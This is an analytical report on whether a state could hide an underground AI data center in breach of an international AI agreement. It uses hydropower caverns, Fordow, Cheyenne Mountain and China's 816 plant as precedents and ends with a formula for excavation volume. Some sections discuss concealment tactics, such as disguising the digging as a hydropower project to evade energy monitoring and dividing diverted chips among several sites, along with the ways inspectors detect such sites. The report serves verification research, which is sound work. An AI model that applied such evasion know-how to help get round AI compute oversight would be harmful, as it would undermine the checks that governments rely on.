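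Floor space is a weaker comparison, because turbine halls are tall and have little floor. Baihetan's two halls hold 16,000 megawatts of generators and together cover about 30,000 square metres. That is two thirds of the floor area of one Abilene building, which holds 103 megawatts of computers. At Abilene's density, a single level in both halls would hold about 68 megawatts of computers. Ten floors in each hall would hold about 680 megawatts, before allowing for the curved roof, lifts and extra equipment (all figures derived).

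A data hall would also release more heat than a hydropower hall, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, while a power station sends nearly all of its electricity out through cables. Large hydropower generators typically lose 1–2% of their output as heat, so Baihetan's would release 160 to 320 megawatts at full power (derived). A gigawatt of computers would release three to six times as much. Baihetan's turbines also lose some energy, as Wang and Zhang put their best efficiency at 96.67%, but most of that loss leaves with the water.

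Hydropower stations show that engineers can move enough water through rock to remove a gigawatt of heat. If the water warms by 10°C, this takes about 24 cubic metres per second (derived). Zhang gives a flow of 1,095 cubic metres per second for a single outlet tunnel at Baihetan, about 46 times as much. A site beside a large river could therefore use a much smaller tunnel than Baihetan's, but the precedent does not help a site without a river.

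Water seepage is also a danger, because Baihetan's caverns are below the level of the reservoir. Tan warns that it could damage electrical equipment or, in the worst case, flood the powerhouse. The builders injected cement into the rock around the caverns to form a barrier, and dug drainage tunnels to catch the water that still gets through. A data center would need at least as much protection, but its owner could choose a drier site.

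### What limits the width of a roof

Before anyone digs, underground rock already carries the weight of the rock above it, and movements of the earth's crust squeeze it from the sides. When crews dig a cavern, the load that the removed rock carried shifts to the rock around it.

For a long round tunnel in unbroken rock, elastic theory gives a simple formula for the highest stress at the tunnel wall:

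highest stress = 3 × larger original stress − smaller original stress

Here the two original stresses are the greatest and least stresses perpendicular to the tunnel before digging. If they are equal, the stress at the wall is twice the original. If one is three times the other, the stress at the wall reaches about 2.7 times the larger. The rock cracks wherever this stress exceeds its strength.

At Baihetan, engineers measured stresses of more than 33 megapascals. The weight of 300 metres of rock produces only about 8 megapascals (derived), so most of that stress must come from sideways pressure. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a cavern will be to dig. Zhang reports the rock's strength was between 2.85 and 5.89 times the largest original stress. At the low end of that range, the formula leaves almost no margin, and thin slabs of rock broke away from the surface (spalling).

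The formula omits the tunnel's width, which matters because real rock contains joints, the natural cracks that divide it into blocks, and a wider roof can release larger blocks. If a wedge doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much but covers only four times the roof area, so each square metre of roof needs twice as much support (derived).

Sideways pressure can help by pressing the blocks together, as in a stone arch, but blocks fall out if the pressure is too low and the rock cracks if it is too high. Tunnels and Tunnelling's *Hybrid design of rock support* lists factors that act together, including the spacing and length of joints, the thickness of rock layers, the roof's shape and span, and the stress in the rock. No single maximum span therefore applies to all rock.

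Crews support a cavern roof mainly with sprayed concrete and rock bolts, which are steel bars fixed into drilled holes to pin the blocks of rock together. At LG-2, where Hamel and Nixon describe the rock as exceptionally good, bolts were enough in most places and crews sprayed concrete only locally. At Baihetan, crews first anchored the roof from small tunnels above it, then dug the hall in small sections and supported each one immediately.

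*Excavation of the Gjovik Olympic Mountain Hall* (1995) gives the usual span of a rock cavern as 15 to 25 metres, with temporary mine caverns reaching 60 metres. Norwegian builders dug the hall in the town of Gjøvik for ice hockey at the 1994 Winter Olympics. It is 61 metres wide, 91 metres long and 25 metres high, and seats more than 5,000 people. *Predicted and measured performance of the 62 m span Norwegian Olympic ice hockey cavern* (Barton, By and colleagues, 1994) gives the span as 62 metres.

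*Gjovik Olympic Hall*, an account by Multiconsult, the engineering firm that worked on the hall, reports that crews removed 140,000 cubic metres of rock. Blasting the rock and supporting the roof took nine months, and the whole project took two years. Before digging began, engineers drilled rock samples, measured the stress in the rock and used computer models to predict how far the roof would move. The measured movements closely matched the predictions.

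Besides Gjøvik, people have worked in a wide cavern at Wudongde, another station on the Jinsha River. The local roads could not safely carry the turbine wheels, so the project dug a cave 50 metres wide and 20 metres high and used it as a factory, with its own ventilation and electrical systems, according to GE's *Heavy Metal*.

| Space | Width | Length | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjøvik ice hockey hall | 61 m | 91 m | 25 m |
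| Wudongde factory | 50 m | Not stated | 20 m |
| Baihetan surge chambers, which absorb pressure changes in the water | Up to 48 m | Round | 112–128 m |
| Baihetan main halls | 34 m | 438 m | 88.7 m |
| Baihetan transformer cavern | 21 m | Not stated | 39.5 m |

Designers avoid such widths when the rock is poor. Baihetan's original layout called for surge chambers up to 60 metres across, in rock with weak layers and closely spaced joints. According to Zhang, the designers had planned for three generators to share each chamber. They reduced this to two and moved some equipment into a separate cavern, which cut the width to 48 metres. Builders usually have no reason to dig a cavern as wide as the rock allows if they can divide its function between several smaller ones.

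### Why builders dig several caverns side by side

A data center is easy to divide between rooms. Gjøvik's hall has about 5,550 square metres of floor, so an Abilene building laid out on one level would need eight halls that size (derived). A builder could get the same floor area from ordinary caverns by making them longer, which doesn't widen the roof and lets crews dig from more places at once if they add access tunnels.

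The caverns need thick walls of rock between them because each one shifts load onto its neighbours. At Baihetan, 60.65 metres of rock separate the main hall from the transformer cavern. According to Zhang, this is 1.96 times the width of the hall, compared with 1.55 to 1.70 at similar projects. The ratio implies a width of about 31 metres, which is probably the width below the crane beams, where the hall is narrower. Even with this much rock between them, digging the transformer cavern changed the stresses around the main hall, so Zu and colleagues had to include it in their model of the hall.

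Closely spaced caverns can also be easier to build than engineers expect. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, modelled the stresses around a group of large caverns planned for a small area. In the model, the roofs were less critical for stability than the engineers had first thought.

Ten Abilene buildings, with about 450,000 square metres of floor and 1,030 megawatts of IT load, give a rough size for a gigawatt site. To hold that much floor, caverns 25 metres wide with three floors would need a combined length of 6 kilometres, for example 20 caverns of 300 metres each. With 40 metres of rock between neighbours, the caverns would cover an area about 1,260 by 300 metres, or 38 hectares. If each cavern were 25 metres high, crews would remove about 3.75 million cubic metres of rock (all figures derived).

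That is about a third more rock than crews removed for the LG-2 powerhouse, and 15% of the rock removed at Baihetan. According to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society, Norwegian tunnelers excavate about 4 million cubic metres in an average year and removed more than 7 million in 2016. The layout leaves out access tunnels and most of the space for cooling equipment and backup power. Even if those doubled the volume, it would be less than a third of Baihetan's.

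The calculation suggests that a gigawatt site is possible. None of the caverns would be unusually wide, and builders have dug much taller ones. But no builder has tried, at anything close to this scale, to fill many similar caverns with computers and give each cavern its own supply of power and cooling.

### The Renaissance design

In *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, Salivio (2026) reported on October 26 that The Renaissance System had launched a design for an underground data center with up to 1,000 megawatts of IT load on 30 acres (12 hectares). The company says the site would need no grid electricity or municipal water and would be protected against drones and electromagnetic pulses. It plans to license the design, and other firms would help adapt it to each site and build it.

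Salivio does not report how deep the halls would be or how crews would dig them. The small area suggests cut-and-cover construction. At Abilene's density, a gigawatt needs about 430,000 square metres of floor, or three to four floors covering the entire 30 acres. An open pit could hold that, but three-floor caverns separated by rock would need about three times the 30 acres (all derived). The company also promises fewer visible structures rather than a completely hidden site. If it does plan an open pit, the design would not count as deep.

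The area is also small compared with a surface site. StorageNewsletter's *Crusoe and Lancium Announce 1.0 Gigawatt AI Data Center Campus in Childress* (2026) gives 270 acres for a planned gigawatt campus in Texas, nine times as much, though a campus usually includes roads, substations and spare land. Renaissance would also need to get a gigawatt of electricity without using the grid, and the company criticizes rival designs that rely on gas-fed fuel cells. Salivio does not report what power source the company would use.

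The company's estimate of more than $100 billion in savings over 30 years, based on the Virginia market, is hard to accept. If it refers to a single gigawatt site, the savings would exceed all of the site's costs other than servers. At Epoch AI's rates, those costs are about $2.3 billion a year, or $68 billion over 30 years (derived).

No one has tested the claims in the field, and the company describes its performance figures as design targets. It hopes to sign its first commercial agreements in Virginia in early 2027, if it can agree on terms with investors and get permits. The design shows that the company thinks there is a market for underground gigawatt sites, but it is very weak evidence that anyone can build one in deep rock.

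### Geology, budgets and secrecy

These precedents may not apply to a hidden data center, because hydropower builders had suitable rock, large public budgets and no need to hide.

The objection about rock applies to LG-2 but not to Baihetan. The rock around Baihetan's left-bank hall is grade III, the middle of a five-grade scale, according to the case study of that hall. A weak layer of clay and soft volcanic rock, about 20 centimetres thick, also cuts through the hall. Models predicted that one wall would move by more than 125 millimetres if this layer was left untreated. The builders dug small tunnels along the layer and filled them with concrete, which reduced how far it slid by 10 to 20 millimetres.

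Conditions on the right bank were worse. Tan reports that parts of the wall and roof moved during excavation until crews added more support. Zu and colleagues conclude that the rock in some places had begun to deform at an increasing rate, and that the extra support prevented sudden movement. Building in mediocre rock is evidently possible, but it takes time and study. Researchers worked on the left-bank hall for nine years. Before construction, crews drilled 4,500 exploratory holes and dug 440 exploratory tunnels totalling 55 kilometres, largely to understand the foundation of the dam.

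A state building a data center would have more choice of site than a dam builder has. A dam has to stand where the river and valley suit it, and the powerhouse has to be close by. A data center needs water and electricity, but pipes and cables can bring them from some distance. The state could look for rock more like LG-2's and abandon a site if the first boreholes showed poor rock.

A government that could afford a gigawatt of AI chips would be spending on the scale of the largest hydropower projects before it dug anything, which weakens the objection that the caverns would cost too much. Power Magazine puts the cost of the whole Baihetan project at $34 billion, including a dam 289 metres high and all 16 generators. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion for a single gigawatt of AI data center. The comparison is rough because Chinese construction is cheap and the Baihetan total doesn't show how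 much the caverns cost.

The hardest objection to answer is that the project would be difficult to keep secret. Digging the 20-cavern layout would remove about 3.75 million cubic metres of solid rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so a heap of the spoil 10 metres high would cover more than 50 hectares (derived). Trucks would have to carry it away for years, and thousands of workers might know about the project. Baihetan's builders, who didn't need secrecy, put a spoil dump with room for about 40 million cubic metres beside the river.

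A state might do better to disguise the digging as part of a real hydropower project than to hide it. The project would explain the spoil, the workers, the transformers and the warm water in the river. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing a data center inside a power plant to evade energy monitoring. At a station the size of Baihetan, the computer caverns would add only about 15% to the excavation, and outsiders might not notice the difference in the size of the spoil heap.

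They might still notice the missing electricity. Wang and Zhang give Baihetan's expected output as 62.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 7.1 gigawatts. A data center with a gigawatt of IT load would draw 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts in total, or 17–21% of that average (derived). An inspector who knew the river's flow and the dam's height could estimate how much power the station should deliver, and a shortfall of that size would be hard to explain.

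## The case that a state could build a mid-sized hidden site: Fordow and other hardened facilities

Iran was digging a uranium enrichment plant into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, by 2004, but foreign governments did not publicly identify it until September 2009. Fordow is the natural model for a middle view of underground AI, in which a determined state could dig room for tens of megawatts of computers, perhaps a few hundred, before anyone stopped it. A hidden site as large as the biggest surface campuses would need too many chips and too much power to escape notice.

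Fordow's builders wanted secrecy and protection from bombs, so the plant is a better precedent in those respects than a converted mine or a hydropower station. It is a poor guide to power supply because enrichment uses very little electricity.

### How Iran built Fordow

An enrichment plant spins uranium, as a gas, in centrifuges to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power stations usually need less than 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Much of what outsiders know about Fordow's origins comes from documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, compared the documents with satellite images and concluded that Iran's military began the plant to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year.

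The project was late from the beginning. An Iranian schedule from the first half of 2002 lists September 2001 as the start of work on the plant and March 2004 as the end. Officials had expected the plant to be 10% complete by the time they wrote the schedule, but they recorded 0%.

Estimates of when construction began at Fordow differ by about five years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Iran says it began in the second half of 2007, while the United States has argued for 2006. Albright's Washington think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security (2009), narrowed its estimate from an 18-month period to the year between June 2006 and June 2007 because an image from June 2006 showed no construction. Its *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* describes building materials beside two tunnel entrances in June 2007 and suggests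 that Iran was turning a smaller tunnel into an industrial hall. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that work began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006.

The captured documents support the earlier date, and Albright and colleagues now call Iran's account deliberately false. Western governments expected the plant to start running in 2010, so it would have taken about eight years from the first work, or four from the restart. Images show hardly any progress between June 2004 and March 2005, so crews were not digging the whole time.

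Design drawings of Fordow show a main hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, with traps in the tunnels to catch blast and debris if bombs hit the entrances. Cotovio and Lendon describe five tunnels leading into the mountain and main halls an estimated 80 to 90 metres below the surface in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*, a 2025 CNN article. Iran had installed about 2,700 centrifuges at the plant by early 2014. It has not published the plant's cost.

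Fordow's location inside a mountain did not keep the plant running. Before the war of June 2025, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that the largest American penetrating bomb reaches a depth of about 60 metres, and that several would probably have to hit the same point to get into Fordow. The United States dropped these bombs on the site that month. The IAEA (2025) lists Fordow among the nuclear facilities that the attacks affected. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials have since said that Iran no longer enriches uranium because of the damage at Fordow and at Natanz, its largest known enrichment site.

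Nobody outside Iran can check how much of Fordow survives. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the IAEA has seen activity at Fordow in satellite images but cannot tell what the activity is for without entering the site.

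Albright told CNN before the American strikes that people overemphasize the need to bring down Fordow's ceilings. He said destroying the tunnels and the electricity supply could stop the plant for months. An AI site would be at least as vulnerable to this kind of attack, because its computers would overheat within minutes of losing their cooling.

### What would fit in Fordow's hall

The planned main hall has 3,250 square metres of floor. At Abilene's density, it would hold about 7.4 megawatts of IT load, with the computing power of roughly 9,000 H100s (both derived). That is less than 1% of the Abilene campus, but not far below the 10 megawatts that could cause a strict agreement to fail. A builder could fit several times more IT load in the hall by using it only for racks and digging other rooms for the electrical and cooling equipment.

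Fordow is a much weaker precedent for an AI site's power supply, because centrifuges need far less electricity than computers. At a generous 100 watts per centrifuge, Iran's 2,700 machines would draw about 0.27 megawatts, roughly as much as two of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Filling the same hall with computers at Abilene's density would multiply that load by 27 (derived). An ordinary local power line could run Fordow's centrifuges, but a 100-megawatt AI site would need a high-voltage line or its own power plant.

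Fordow is good evidence that a state can dig and equip a hall large enough to matter under a strict agreement, but almost no evidence that it can hide a large supply of electricity.

The hall could also have been larger. When inspectors first visited in October 2009, Iranian crews were cutting rock to enlarge one of the equipment areas. Unlike the owner of a converted bunker, a state with its own tunneling crews on site can keep enlarging the site.

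### The deeper site near Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop on the surface at Natanz. Two months later Iran announced it would build a replacement in the nearby mountains. Analysts call the site Pickaxe Mountain. Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) puts it at least 80 metres underground and reports that neither the war of June 2025 nor the 2026 bombing campaign touched it.

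Crews were still at work six years after the announcement. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) cites a CNN report that the United States is developing ways to strike it.

Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site is no longer secret, and analysts follow its progress in satellite images. It still supports the case for a mid-sized site, because Iran has kept digging for years while its enemies watched. A state that expected other governments to protest but not attack might accept early discovery and rely on the rock for protection. This is risky, because Iran's enemies eventually bombed Fordow.

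### Cheyenne Mountain and the 816 plant

The United States and China dug much larger military sites during the Cold War. Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, houses a command center for the joint American and Canadian air defence force. Crews began blasting in 1961 and the center opened in 1966. The usual figure for its cost is $142.4 million, or about $1.45 billion in today's dollars (derived from consumer prices). This includes the buildings and electronics as well as the excavation, so it is a poor guide to the cost of digging alone.

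Cheyenne Mountain's chambers cover 5.1 acres (about 20,600 square metres) under roughly 600 metres of granite, and hold 15 steel buildings on springs. Six diesel generators of 1.75 megawatts each provide backup power, 10.5 megawatts in all. The site shows that a government can run a fairly large electrical load deep in rock for decades. It provides no evidence about whether such a site could be kept secret, because the government announced the project and journalists covered it.

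China's 816 plant is a closer match for the middle view. Army engineers began digging it in 1967 in the hills at Fuling, near Chongqing, to house reactors that would make plutonium for nuclear weapons. The government stopped work in 1984, before the plant had produced anything. It kept the site secret until 2002 and later opened it to tourists. According to Chinese press reports, the plant has 104,000 square metres of floor space, and more than 60,000 soldiers worked there. They removed about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock, 40% of what the 20-cavern gigawatt layout would need.

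| Site | Floor area | Rock overhead | Construction | Cost | IT load at Abilene's density (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, planned main hall | 3,250 m² | 80–90 m | About 2002 to 2010, with a pause | Not published | 7 MW |
| Cheyenne Mountain | 20,600 m² of chambers | About 600 m | 1961 to 1966 | $142.4 million, about $1.45 billion today | 47 MW on one level |
| 816 plant | 104,000 m² | Up to about 200 m | 1967 to 1984, unfinished | 746 million yuan | 238 MW |

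The 816 plant's cost of 746 million yuan is hard to compare with modern costs because China built it with soldiers' labour and at prices set by the state.

Judging by floor area alone, the 816 plant could hold a few hundred megawatts of AI computers, the top of the middle view's range. But China spent 17 years on the plant without finishing it, and hid the work when the public could not buy detailed satellite images. A state starting today would have better drilling equipment, but the work would be much harder to hide.

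### How many chips a state could hide

A hidden site also needs chips, which may be harder to hide than the digging. *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of the traceable chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments could find the others through the chip companies' customer records.

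The group explains its reasoning in a supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

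The power this requires depends on the age of the chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts by themselves and about 150 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the network, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100. Abilene, which has newer chips, needs only about 0.81 kilowatts of IT load for the same computing power as one H100 (derived).

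The bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives a similar ratio. It lists a 700-watt chip and a newer 1,400-watt chip with about 3.8 times the performance, so the newer chip needs 47% less power for the same work (derived). Peak performance figures may overstate the newer chip's advantage, because manufacturers often quote them for less precise arithmetic.

| Hidden computing power | IT load with H100s | IT load with chips like Abilene's | Fordow main halls needed for the newer chips |
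|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 150 MW | 81 MW | 11 |
| 500,000 | 750 MW | 404 MW | 54 |
| 1.5 million | 2,250 MW | 1,210 MW | 163 |

All the figures in the table are derived, except Teague and colleagues' 150 megawatts. Power for cooling and electrical losses would come on top.

The scenario's covert project would therefore need about 400 to 750 megawatts, which is above the middle view's usual limit for one site. The chips in the median estimate would need more than a gigawatt. If the AI Futures Project is right, a shortage of chips would not keep a hidden Chinese site small. But the group was estimating how many chips could disappear, not whether China could power them all at one underground site. Chips made in 2028 or 2029 would also need less electricity for the same work. A country that buys fewer chips than China would have fewer to divert.

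### Whether a site of this size would matter

The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 needed only about 300 megawatts. A hidden site with the same power and newer chips would be more capable, but it would still fall behind the leaders if they kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have a fifth as many.

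According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to build AI that improves itself fast enough to give it a decisive advantage, so other governments would have years to find the site. The estimate depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which the scenario's agreement also tries to limit. One critic, commenting on the group's announcement, argues that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. In that case, even a site the size of Fordow could be dangerous.

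Teague and colleagues also consider hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They judge underwater data centers a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement and think underground sites would be easier to run, mainly because of repairs. They note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour (derived). Technicians could reach a broken connection more easily in a tunnel than in a sealed capsule under the sea.

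A compact group of caverns would suit a large AI cluster better than a long, narrow hall like Fordow's. According to the same study, the optical cables that usually link racks to the nearest network switches reach about 50 metres, a fifth of the length of that hall, though longer links exist.

Teague and colleagues think a data center would be even easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building than in a mine or cavern. This is a serious objection to the middle view, because a state with only 10 or 20 megawatts to hide might not dig at all. A state has more reason to build in rock if it also expects the site to be bombed. Iran, for example, told the IAEA in 2009 that it had put Fordow underground because of threats of attack.

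### How outsiders have noticed digging

Satellites photographed Fordow's tunnel entrances and excavation spoil in 2004, five years before anyone publicly identified the plant. Britain, France, Israel and the United States had known about the site for many years, according to Albright and colleagues, but could not agree on its purpose. In late 2007, satellite images of work at the site led one of the four to suspect a nuclear use. Another added information, probably from human sources. By early 2009 they were confident that Iran was building an enrichment plant, because they had learned what equipment was going in, such as pipes for the centrifuges.

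Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009, apparently because it knew foreign governments had discovered it. The leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced its existence four days later.

Supporters of the middle view can point to those five years, twice as long as Abilene took to build. Sceptics can answer that Fordow did not stay secret, since Western governments identified it before it had enriched any uranium. Both points are correct, but it is unclear how typical Fordow is, because the known cases exclude any sites that stayed hidden.

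Analysts probably notice new digging sooner now. Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that the Institute for Science and International Security found another Iranian site in the mountains near Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Construction became visible in December 2025, a new road appeared by January 2026, and the institute's analysts described the site publicly in November 2026. They do not know its purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the tunnel entrances resemble those of Iranian missile bases, but it was too early to be sure.

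Outsiders can know about a tunnel complex without knowing what is in it, even when the government has disclosed some of its contents. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside a tunnel complex there. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

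Outsiders can easily misjudge the purpose of an underground site such as Beijing Military City. The Financial Times has reported that China is building this very large military complex southwest of Beijing, with signs of underground construction. It also reported that American officials think the complex is a wartime command center. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a blog post, gives its area as about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) and suggests that it could conceal an AI data center. The post cites the site's size, heavy security and room to expand, but a command center would have these too, and nobody has reported AI computers there.

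Unlike Fordow, an AI site would release a large flow of heat that observers could detect. Teague and colleagues note that satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear power station in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres. A mid-sized AI site would leave a much fainter trace. They estimate that 150 megawatts could warm the surface of calm water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, compared with natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C in steadier seas. Inspectors could use warm water to decide where to look, but it would not be enough to identify a data center, because factories and power stations also release it.

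Inspectors who get inside a site can usually tell what it is for. The IAEA's team reached Fordow about a month after the announcement, and its centrifuge specialists could infer from the pipes what some of the equipment was for. They also saw Iranian workers removing pipes from one hall, and when they returned two weeks later, all the pipes there were gone. Several inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence of a plan to make weapon-grade uranium. Racks and cooling pipes would be just as easy to recognize, so an agreement that let inspectors enter a suspicious tunnel within days would make a site like Fordow much less useful to its owner. Without that right, observers might watch a site for years and still disagree about its purpose.

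### Why the middle view stops short of a gigawatt

The rock would allow a state to build a 1,000-megawatt site instead of a 300-megawatt one. The case for a limit is that a larger site gives outsiders more to notice. A site with 200 megawatts of IT load would draw 240 to 300 megawatts in total, about as much as a small city (derived). A site with a gigawatt of IT load would draw five times as much power and hold five times as many racks. It would probably also need a longer dig or more workers, who might reveal the site.

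The limited supply of chips is another reason for a state to build a smaller site. At Abilene's ratio, a gigawatt of IT load would power about 1.24 million H100-equivalents (derived), more than 80% of the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could divert. A gigawatt site would therefore put most of China's diverted chips in one place, where an inspection or an air strike could end the whole project.

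The state could instead divide the 1.5 million across six sites of about 200 megawatts each. That would protect the computers better against attack but make it more likely that at least one site would be discovered. If each site had an 80% chance of staying hidden, independently of the others, all six would stay hidden only 26% of the time. At 50% each, the chance would be less than 2% (both derived). If one site were discovered, the state would lose only a sixth of its computers, but the discovery would prove that it had broken the agreement and give other governments a reason to search for the rest.

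## How much floor and rock a megawatt needs

A gigawatt of IT load would need about 2.2 million cubic metres of excavation if its cooling and generating equipment stood on the surface, and about 4.4 million if nearly all of that equipment went underground (both derived). For comparison, crews removed 2.79 million cubic metres of rock for the LG-2 powerhouse in Quebec. Sceptics expect a lack of space to keep underground sites small, and the volume of rock per megawatt is the first way to test that. Pumps, chillers and switchgear affect this volume more than the computers do.

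### The volume formula

One formula gives the size of the excavation:

V = P × (a × h / p + g) × (1 + t)

- V is the excavated volume in cubic metres.
- P is the IT load in kilowatts.
- p is the number of kilowatts per rack.
- a is the floor area per rack in square metres, including aisles.
- h is the height of rock that crews dig out for each storey, in metres.
- g is the volume of plant rooms, which hold the electrical and cooling equipment, in cubic metres per kilowatt.
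- t is the volume of tunnels and shafts as a share of the volume of the rooms.

Dividing P by p gives the number of racks, and multiplying that by a and h gives the volume of the computer halls. The plant rooms have a separate term because their size depends on the power they handle, not the number of racks.

AI sites also have networking and storage racks, which draw much less power than the compute racks (the ones with AI chips). To keep the formula simple, p is the whole IT load divided by the number of compute racks, and a includes the floor that the other racks take up.

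### Rack power

TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) puts Nvidia's GB300 rack at around 150 kilowatts and its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at about 225 kilowatts. Equipment makers design for similar loads. Converge Digest's *Schneider Electric Plans for 142 kW NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Racks* describes a data center design for GB300 racks at 142 kilowatts each, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling per Vera Rubin rack.

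Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a standard plan for companies that build AI sites, gives the Vera Rubin cabinet a higher rating of 330 kilowatts. This is probably the most the cabinet's power supply can deliver, since Supermicro (2026) fits each cabinet with four 110-kilowatt power shelves, and three would supply 330 kilowatts with the fourth in reserve.

Complete designs give a better value for p than ratings of single racks. Siemens (2026) has published an electrical design for about 100 megawatts of Vera Rubin racks. One version has 32 repeating units and an IT load of about 103 megawatts. Nvidia and Supermicro both put 16 compute racks in a unit. If Siemens does the same, each compute rack accounts for 201 kilowatts of IT load (derived). Foxconn's figures imply 280 kilowatts of total power per rack. At Siemens' ratio of 136 megawatts of facility capacity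 to 100 of IT load, that is 207 kilowatts of IT load per rack (derived), which is close to the Siemens result.

The three cases below use 200 kilowatts per compute rack, although Nvidia's example site has 1,536 compute racks for about 250 megawatts, or 163 kilowatts each. To reach that total, its four halls must hold 24 units each. Nvidia normally puts 18 in a hall and reserves the denser arrangement for a version called MaxLPS, which Siemens describes as a way to get more computing from a fixed power supply. With 18 units per hall, the same 250 megawatts would serve 1,152 racks at 217 kilowatts each (derived).

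### Floor area and height

Each compute rack needs about 6 square metres of floor, including its share of supporting cabinets and aisles (derived). *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an Nvidia recommendation of 32 by 48 inches per cabinet, about 1 square metre, or a block of four floor tiles, about 1.5 square metres. Supermicro's unit of 16 compute racks also has 12 racks for networking, storage and memory and four coolant distribution units, which pump liquid to the racks. That makes two cabinets for every compute rack, or 3 square metres on the larger footprint, which is doubled to allow for aisles.

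Real buildings are far roomier. Nvidia's example has 972,500 square feet (about 90,000 square metres) under one roof, or 59 square metres per compute rack. *AI Sovereignty* says computer halls take up 65% of an average data center's space. At that share, the halls in Nvidia's example would have 38 square metres per compute rack (derived).

The 65% is probably too high for liquid-cooled AI racks, which use much more power per square metre of hall. At 15 square metres per rack, the halls would occupy about a quarter of Nvidia's building, close to the 28% that Bluebird planned for racks in its Missouri mine. This report uses that value for a.

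The assumed excavated height is 8 metres per storey, which matches a cavern 25 metres high with three floors. Supermicro's tallest racks have about 2.3 metres of equipment space. The rest of the height goes to pipes, cable trays, power bars, the floor structure and the curve of the roof.

### Plant rooms

Nvidia's building has about 67,000 square metres of floor outside the data halls, or 270 per megawatt. This space holds chillers, pumps, coolant distribution units, air handlers, network rooms, offices and a service corridor. At a height of 8 metres, its volume is 2.2 cubic metres per kilowatt (derived), compared with 0.6 for the halls when each rack draws 200 kilowatts.

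If the state doesn't mind visible equipment, it can leave the chillers and main pumps on the surface with the generators and the substation. Crews then dig plant space only for equipment that has to be near the racks. Assuming this equipment takes up half of the plant space in Nvidia's building, g is 1.1.

The other layout puts as much as possible underground, including equipment that a surface campus keeps outdoors. Power stations give a rough idea of the space this equipment needs. LG-2's powerhouse took 0.52 cubic metres of excavation per kilowatt of generators. At Baihetan, a transformer cavern as long as the main hall would have a volume of about 0.05 cubic metres per kilowatt. With 1.36 kilowatts of supply per kilowatt of IT load, as in Siemens' design, generators and transformers together would need about 0.8 cubic metres per kilowatt of IT load (all derived). Adding this to the 2.2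 for indoor plant gives a g of 3.0.

This allowance is rough because gas turbines and diesel engines are shaped differently from water turbines and need shafts for air and exhaust. It is also generous for a site with a grid connection. Nvidia provides standby generators for the core network and critical cooling equipment, which are a small part of the total load, and lets the AI racks stop in a power cut.

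The two layouts differ less in how they release heat. Nvidia's design uses dry coolers, which are banks of fans that blow outside air over pipes of warm water. Dry coolers cannot work in a sealed cavern, so an underground plant would need heat exchangers and a body of water instead.

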